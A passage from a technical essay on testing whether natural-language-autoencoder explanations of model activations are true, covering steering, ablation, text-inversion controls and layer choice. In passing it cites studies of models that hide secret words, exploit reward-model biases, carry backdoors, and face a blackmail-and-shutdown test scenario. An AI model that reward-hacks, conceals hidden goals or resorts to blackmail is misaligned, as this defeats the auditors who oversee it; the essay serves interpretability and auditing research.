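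The researchers chose the closing ">" of the reward function's tag, where the reward information appeared strongly in the explanations. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in five sampled explanations, averaged the resulting differences, and added the average to the activation at that token only. They repeated this ten times with new explanations. Odd answers became more common than with a random vector, and the model always answered with a number.

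This is better evidence than the couplet, because the edit changes the information about even numbers, and the model has to work out what that means for its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captures a belief that comes before the choice of number. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* offers a weaker reading, in which the added vector carries the content of the edit and the model responds as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers lose points. On that reading, the experiment shows that the state affects the choice, but the state could be a representation of the instructions or a leaning toward certain answers. The result is also fragile, since small changes to the prompt alter how often Opus gives even numbers, and the experiment doesn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

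The random vector shows that not just any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. It doesn't show that the AV had to read the activation first, because the vector being tested comes from the AR, which takes only text as input. Vitenko's results make this a serious concern. Vitenko edited the explanations at 35 points in a single solution so that they predicted a next step instead of a doubt, and combined the differences into one fixed direction. Adding this direction at paragraph breaks in other problems, to activations the AV had never described, shortened solutions on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. Vitenko notes that hand-written text has not been tested and might have worked as well.

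The couplet experiment lacks a control that runs the AR on two hand-written descriptions of a poem, one about a rabbit and one about a mouse, and steers with the difference between the two outputs. If that changed the rhyme just as often, we would learn a lot about the AR from the original success, but little about what the AV found at the newline.

### Why steering doesn't identify the component

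Even a perfect steering result would leave open which head or MLP wrote "rabbit". The edited activation is

$$h + v = e + \sum_j a_j + v$$

where $v$ is the added vector. From that layer on, the model receives only the total at this token. If a head had supplied 4 units of "rabbit" and an MLP 1, or the other way round, $h$ would be the same, and so would the result of adding $v$ to it. Finding the writer requires changing the terms one at a time, before they are added up.

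Ablation does this, but the concern that Sun and colleagues raise still applies, since it can single out a component that merely passes a signal on. The reverse experiment is a useful complement. One takes head A's output from the carrot couplet, inserts it into a run on a couplet with a different rhyme, and measures how much of the gap in claim frequency it closes:

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{f_{\text{inserted}} - f_{\text{other}}}{f_{\text{carrot}} - f_{\text{other}}}$$

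Suppose 60% of explanations mention a rabbit for the carrot couplet and 5% do for the other one. If inserting head A's output raises the 5% to 38%, it has restored 33 of the 55 percentage points, or 60% of the difference. Head A's output is then enough to make many explanations mention a rabbit for a text with no carrot in it. But that output depends on the outputs of earlier components, so tracing "rabbit" further back requires repeating the experiment on them.

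## What agreement and disagreement between the views indicate

Suppose the AV mentions a rabbit at the couplet's newline, and the activation and head A, which attends to "carrot", both have unusually high claim scores for "rabbit". Every check favours the explanation, but the three pieces of evidence overlap heavily because they all come from one run of one model on one prompt.

Some of the agreement follows from arithmetic. Component scores add up to the activation's score, so if the activation scores 2.9 for "rabbit", some components must have supplied that score, even if the direction measures something else. Finding them shows where the score came from, but it doesn't make the claim more likely to be true. A direction from the AR may also share the AV's mistakes, because the two were trained together.

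A probe trained on separate labelled texts is more independent, but the prompt can still mislead both the probe and the AV. In Anthropic's blackmail test, the engineer who plans to shut Claude down is also having an affair. The AV could infer from such a convenient plot that the scenario was invented. A probe for "suspects a test" could respond to the same plot, and attention heads would carry information about the plot from the tokens that describe it. All three views would then agree even if Claude did not suspect a test.

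### Identifying an activation without describing it

Good reconstruction doesn't settle whether a claim is true either. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld argue that it shows only that a text identifies an activation. They imagine an explanation with two claims: the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The AR can roughly locate the activation from the first claim, and may not need the second, which concerns what the activation does.

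The second part lowers the training loss if it moves the AR's estimate closer to the activation, whether or not it is true. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words shift the estimate. Suppressing the activation could distinguish the two claims, because they imply different effects on what the model writes.

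Component scores have a similar limit. Heads that attend to "unfortunately" and score highly for apologetic language support the explanation's first claim, about apologetic language. But the sum of contributions has no term for the model's goal, so the second claim, about that goal, still needs a behavioural test.

The best experimental support for the argument is probably an NLA by Zhang and Turner that made almost only false claims. Its FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal one, as *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* notes. The deletion test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues seems to count against the argument, because deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that every claim in that test was about the text, so it didn't cover claims about what the model is doing. They add that related false claims mattered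 more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the AR responds to closeness of subject.

Identifying and describing are harder to separate for a claim such as "the model plans to end with 'rabbit'". If the activation encodes the plan, a true description of the plan also helps the AR find the activation. But "the text is about a rabbit" might help it just as much, and then we can't tell from the reconstruction which of the two is right.

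### Rivals that differ in one claim

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï) tested this on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, scoring each text by how closely the AR's output for it matched the activation. The AV's explanation of a conversation scored higher than its explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When another model changed a single claim in the explanation, such as "trademark" to "copyright", the original scored higher than the altered version only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 percentage points), compared with 50% for guessing.

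Changing one claim in an explanation increased the angle between the AR's output and the activation by only 0.06 degrees on average. A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, and using another conversation's explanation increased it by 23.86 degrees. So the AR is more sensitive to rewording than to a changed claim. Its output may still weakly reflect whether a claim is true, since mechanical word swaps that weren't intended to falsify a claim gave results of 48% to 51%.

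Explanations with one changed claim identified the right activation among 40 candidates 94.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the originals. Chalnev's explanations could therefore contain many false claims and still reach the reported 95.7% among 1,000 candidates. Denamganaï also notes that linear probes classified the same activations better than Chalnev's verbalizer did.

But the 60.2% figure has a serious weakness, because Denamganaï assumes that the AV's original explanation is true. For the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, Lek and colleagues found that the text supported only 7.4% of claims. If "trademark" was wrong to begin with, both claims being compared are false, and even a perfect judge of truth would have to guess. The figure may therefore understate how well the AR recognizes true claims. The result also comes from only 35 conversations and one NLA, and the changed claims are all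 about the text, so it doesn't cover claims about plans or beliefs.

### Text inversion

A verbalizer can also be right without reading anything deeper about the model's state. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli et al., 2026) describes a problem called text inversion, in which the oracle recovers the words near the activation and paraphrases them. If the text has just mentioned modular arithmetic and the oracle answers that the model is unsure about it, the oracle may only have recovered the phrase. Oracles are especially prone to this because some 600,000 of their roughly one million training examples train them to produce words before or after a given position.

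A longer post on the same experiments, *current activation oracles are hard to use*, describes a test in which text inversion can't help. Qwen3 32B received maths problems that were either complete or lacked information needed to solve them. For example, one version gave a swimming pool's length and width, and the other only its floor area. The researchers then took 54 neutral fragments, such as "That means we only need to", that fitted the model's reasoning in both versions, so the oracle received activations from identical words in different problems. It gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified what was missing. Even when the problem was complete, it reported missing information 59% of the time.

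Oracles can detect some things that the text doesn't show. When researchers weakly steered a model toward talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the steering before a language model reading the output could detect any change. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest but significant reductions in vagueness and hallucination from training data designed to make text inversion less useful.

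*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reconstructs the input text from activations and answers the questions from the reconstructed text. On half the tasks, this did as well as verbalizing the activations. Success on those tasks is therefore not evidence that a verbalizer conveys information beyond what is in the prompt.

NLAs are trained on a different task but can have the same problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sometimes saw explanations quote the context word for word. An NLA can't reproduce a long context in full, because its explanations are under 500 tokens, but it can summarize one. Denamganaï reports that Anurin concluded the released NLAs largely do this. One model's explanations remained usable by another model's AR, with a loss equal to about 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. That makes sense if the explanations are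 mostly summaries, since a summary of the text isn't specific to one model.

Text inversion also limits what agreement with the components can show. "Carrot" is in the couplet, so we would expect it in some heads' outputs, the activation and the explanation. The agreement is real, but a careful reader could have made the same claim from the prompt alone.

### Different secrets behind the same prompt

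The best evidence against the text-inversion objection comes from the taboo models of Torrielli and colleagues, where explanations of the same text named the model's own secret word far more often than another model's secret word. The prompts that asked for the secret contained none of the secret words, so the AV can't have found them by recovering the prompt. But this evidence concerns single words that training had made unusually prominent, and it may not carry over to a belief the model forms during one conversation.

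Bazzani and Mossing offer a weaker reply. They asked Qwen3-8B about a blog author's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language, using 32 wordings of each question. With almost every wording, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA explanations of a few activations than from the text itself. The explanations evidently stated information that Qwen couldn't report from reading the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a better reader could find much of that information there. The AV's early training on Claude's summaries may also have taught it to comment on style and period more readily than Qwen does.

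Jakkli and colleagues recommend running a verbalizer without the activation as a standard control. In their tests on topics censored in China, the oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. For an NLA, one could replace the real activation with the average one and count how often the claim still appears. A second control would be to give an ordinary language model the text and ask for the same kind of description. If that model also predicts "rabbit" from the first line, the AV's mention of a rabbit is weaker evidence about the activation.

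### How much a passed check is worth

The value of a check depends on how often false claims pass it. If a claim has probability $\pi$ of being true beforehand, and the check passes a share $p_T$ of true claims and $p_F$ of false ones, then

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{\pi\, p_T}{\pi\, p_T + (1-\pi)\, p_F}$$

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones pass the check. A pass then raises the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 67%. If better controls cut the share of false claims that pass to 10%, a pass raises the probability to 89%. Making the check more sensitive helps much less. Even if every true claim passed, a pass would raise the probability to only 71% if 40% of false claims still passed.

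False passes may well be common, because most of an NLA's false claims are still related to the subject. Testing the claim against a close alternative, such as "mouse" for "rabbit", therefore helps, but only a little if the AR's preference between two such claims is right 60.2% of the time, as in Denamganaï's comparison. If the two claims seem equally likely beforehand, the one the AR prefers is then about 60% likely to be true.

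A starting probability of 50% is also high for the open models. For Qwen2.5-7B, Lek and colleagues found support for 7.4% of claims about the text. With that as the starting probability, the same two checks give 14% and 39%. Šekrst and Geld propose treating the error rate on checkable claims as a minimum for claims about the model's processing, since the AV may be no more reliable on those. On that view, even a good check may leave a claim about a belief more likely false than true.

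A second check adds little evidence if it tends to pass the same claims as the first. Suppose again that each check passes 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones, starting from even odds. If the checks' results are independent among true claims and among false ones, 64% of true claims and 16% of false ones pass both, so a claim that passes both has an 80% chance of being true. But if the same claims tend to pass both, say 75% of true ones and 35% of false ones, that chance is 68%, barely above the 67% after one check. Such overlap is likely when both checks use the same direction on the same activation. To measure it, one could run both checks on claims about the text that are known to be false and count how many pass both.

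A failed check is also evidence against the claim. In the original example, it lowers the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 25%, but the check may have failed for another reason.

### Reading a disagreement

Before interpreting a disagreement, one should test the claim's direction on texts with known answers, at the layer the NLA reads. If the direction works on those texts, the whole activation's score is the most useful one to check next, because the AV receives the whole activation and not its components. In the table, "high" means clearly above the scores for unrelated claims.

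| Explanation | Activation's score | Component scores | Possible reason | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the claim | Ordinary | None high | Confabulation | Count how often the AV makes the claim for matched texts and for the average activation |
| Makes the claim | Ordinary | None high | Nonlinear encoding | Compare a linear and a nonlinear probe on new texts |
| Makes the claim | High | None high | Many small contributions | Ablate the 50 top-ranked components together and compare with random groups of 50 |
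| Omits the claim | Ordinary | Some high, others strongly negative | Contributions that cancel | Ablate the positive and negative groups separately |
| Omits the claim | Ordinary | High early, strongly negative later | Misleading attribution of an erased output | Remove the early contribution from the later components' inputs and recompute their outputs |
| Omits the claim | Lower than at an earlier layer | High in early layers | Content from an earlier layer | Verbalize the earlier activation |
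| Omits the claim | High | Some high | Content that hardly helps reconstruction | Add the claim to the explanation and measure the change in the AR's error |
| Omits the claim | High | Some high | Content the model can't put into words | Strengthen the claim's direction and see whether the AV ever mentions it |

Several reasons can apply at once, and nobody seems to have tried the whole set of tests on an NLA.

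### Claims that the components don't seem to support

Given the error rates of the open models, confabulation is the most likely reason for an unsupported claim. The choice of matched text matters because a confabulation can still depend on the activation. If the AV produces "rabbit" only because of "carrot", its explanation of a text about tax law won't mention rabbits, and the claim will look specific to the couplet. A better control is a sentence about a carrot that doesn't rhyme. If explanations of that sentence mention a rabbit just as often, the rhyme didn't prompt the claim.

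A claim can also be true without changing the average score along any single direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that NLAs may be able to read information that a model stores nonlinearly, which linear probes and SAEs can miss. Suppose a claim is true when two coordinates are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and false when they are (1, −1) or (−1, 1), with all four equally common. The average score along every direction is then zero whether the claim is true or false. But the product of the coordinates is 1 when the claim is true and −1 when it is false, so a small neural network can easily distinguish the two. If head A writes one coordinate and an MLP writes the other, neither output alone supports the claim.

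However, a nonlinear probe can repeat the AV's mistake by working out an answer that the activation doesn't contain. Given enough examples, it could learn to infer "Texas" from "Dallas". A useful check is to train the same kind of probe on a very early layer as well. If it does equally well there, where the target model has had few layers in which to retrieve "Texas", the probe is probably doing the inference itself.

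When the activation scores highly and no component stands out, the support may be spread thinly across many components. Suppose each of 600 components adds 0.01 units toward the claim, and each component's score normally varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.05. A shift of 0.01 in one component is too small to detect, but together the shifts add 6 units. If the components vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is only about 1.2, so the total is about five standard deviations above normal. In this case, looking for a single responsible component was a mistake, and the explanation may be good.

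### Content missing from the explanation

If an explanation doesn't mention something, that is only weak evidence that the activation doesn't contain it. In the blackmail test, Claude sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations didn't express this suspicion even at the tokens right next to the statement. They leave the reason to future work.

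An explanation is sometimes right to omit a concept that appears in the component scores. If two contributions to "rabbit" cancel before the AV reads the activation, the scores show part of the computation that an explanation of the activation shouldn't include. The scores can also mislead if the later component was erasing the earlier one's output, as in the example from Janiak and colleagues. They then make it look as if the earlier component put "rabbit" into the final activation and the later one added independent evidence against it. The recomputation in the table distinguishes erasure from independent opposition.

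If the activation itself scores highly but the AV's explanation omits the claim, the training objective may be the reason. For example, a component of 3 units toward "rabbit" in an activation of length 50 becomes 0.06 after rescaling to length 1. If the AR's reconstruction lacks this component completely, adding it can reduce the squared error by at most $0.06^2 = 0.0036$, which is about 2% of the average error of 0.15 in the earlier example. Describing the genre or the last few words could easily reduce the error more.

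Bazzani and Mossing found signs of this in their training runs. For one evaluation, they had Qwen answer maths problems without written reasoning and checked whether the explanations mentioned a plausible method, such as Vieta's formula. The explanations' score rose early in training and then fell, although reconstruction kept improving. Scores for identifying a book's period rose and fell in the same way. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the explanations may lose information useful to an auditor in favour of information that helps reconstruction more. An earlier checkpoint of the same NLA is therefore worth trying when a claim is missing from the explanation.

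They also consider that the information may be absent, or that the NLA hasn't yet learned to report it. Absence seems plausible in their test of misleading hints, where Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked and then one with a wrong answer marked. The NLA's explanations had to reveal whether a wrong reply was due to the mark. Performance didn't change with the NLA's design or with training after the first 100 steps. An activation may contain little about what the model would have answered in a different situation, in which case we shouldn't expect any component score to show it either.

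The remaining possibility is that the model has information it can't express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this concern speculative and give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. A model may be unable to state the trigger even though other interpretability methods can detect it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* likewise distinguishes a concept's presence in an activation from an oracle's ability to turn it into the intended answer.

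One can distinguish such a blind spot from ordinary omission by adding the claim's direction to the activation at increasing strengths. Bazzani and Mossing used a similar procedure with 58 concepts to measure how sensitive their NLAs were. If the AV starts mentioning the claim once the direction is strong enough, it can express the claim but had been omitting it. If it never does, a blind spot is more likely, provided that adding the direction changes the target model's behaviour in the expected way. Otherwise, the direction may be wrong.

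### Explanations from different layers

An explanation can also miss something because it describes the wrong layer. The clearest example is the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits supposed reward-model biases. The NLA that revealed the general idea of such biases read a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for that idea. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that its explanations sometimes named the invented Oxford study from which the model had learned about the biases. NLAs at two thirds of the model's depth often mentioned individual biases, but not the general idea or the study. The earlier work hadn't found the general feature at later layers either.

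An auditor with only the later NLA would have learned that the model tends to put chocolate in recipes, but might have missed why. The released NLAs for open models all read activations about two thirds of the way through the model, as Torrielli and colleagues point out, so they could miss similar things.

The earlier contributions are still terms in the later sum. They may have disappeared from the explanation because later components erased them or moved the information to another direction. Later components may also have added so much else that the old content became a small part of the activation. Since the AV receives every activation at the same length, the old content then reaches it more weakly. The claim score at each layer, divided by the activation's length, would show this fading.

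Bazzani and Mossing found that a single NLA's performance depended on which layer the activation came from. They trained the NLA on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, but for taboo models with the secret words "snow", "ship", "moon", "jump", "smile" and "flag", it named the word more reliably from an early-layer activation. It also recognized a concept they injected at layer 12 better from activations at layers 12 and 18 than from those at layer 24.

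This led them to build a multilayer NLA, whose AV receives the activations from layers 8 to 35 at once. The AR still reconstructs only layer 24, because reconstructing more layers brought no benefit. The multilayer version was better at naming the six secret words and the injected concepts, and about as good or better on the other evaluations. They acknowledge that the improvement on injected concepts is unsurprising, since the AV now receives the layer where the injection happens.

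For a comparison with components, the extra layers are a complication, because the explanation no longer describes one sum. A contribution from layer 20 is part of 16 of the 28 activations, and one from layer 30 is part of six. If each layer $\ell$ has its own direction $u_\ell$ for the claim, and $w_\ell$ is the weight one gives that layer, a component in layer $m$ with contribution $a_j$ gets the score

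$$\sum_{\ell=\max(8,\,m)}^{35} w_\ell\,(u_\ell \cdot a_j)$$

This follows from the definition of the running sum, but the right weights depend on how the AV uses the layers, which nobody seems to have measured. One could estimate the weights by replacing one layer's activation at a time with its average and counting how often the claim disappears. If "rabbit" disappears only when layer 12 is replaced, the heads and MLPs up to layer 12 are the ones to examine.
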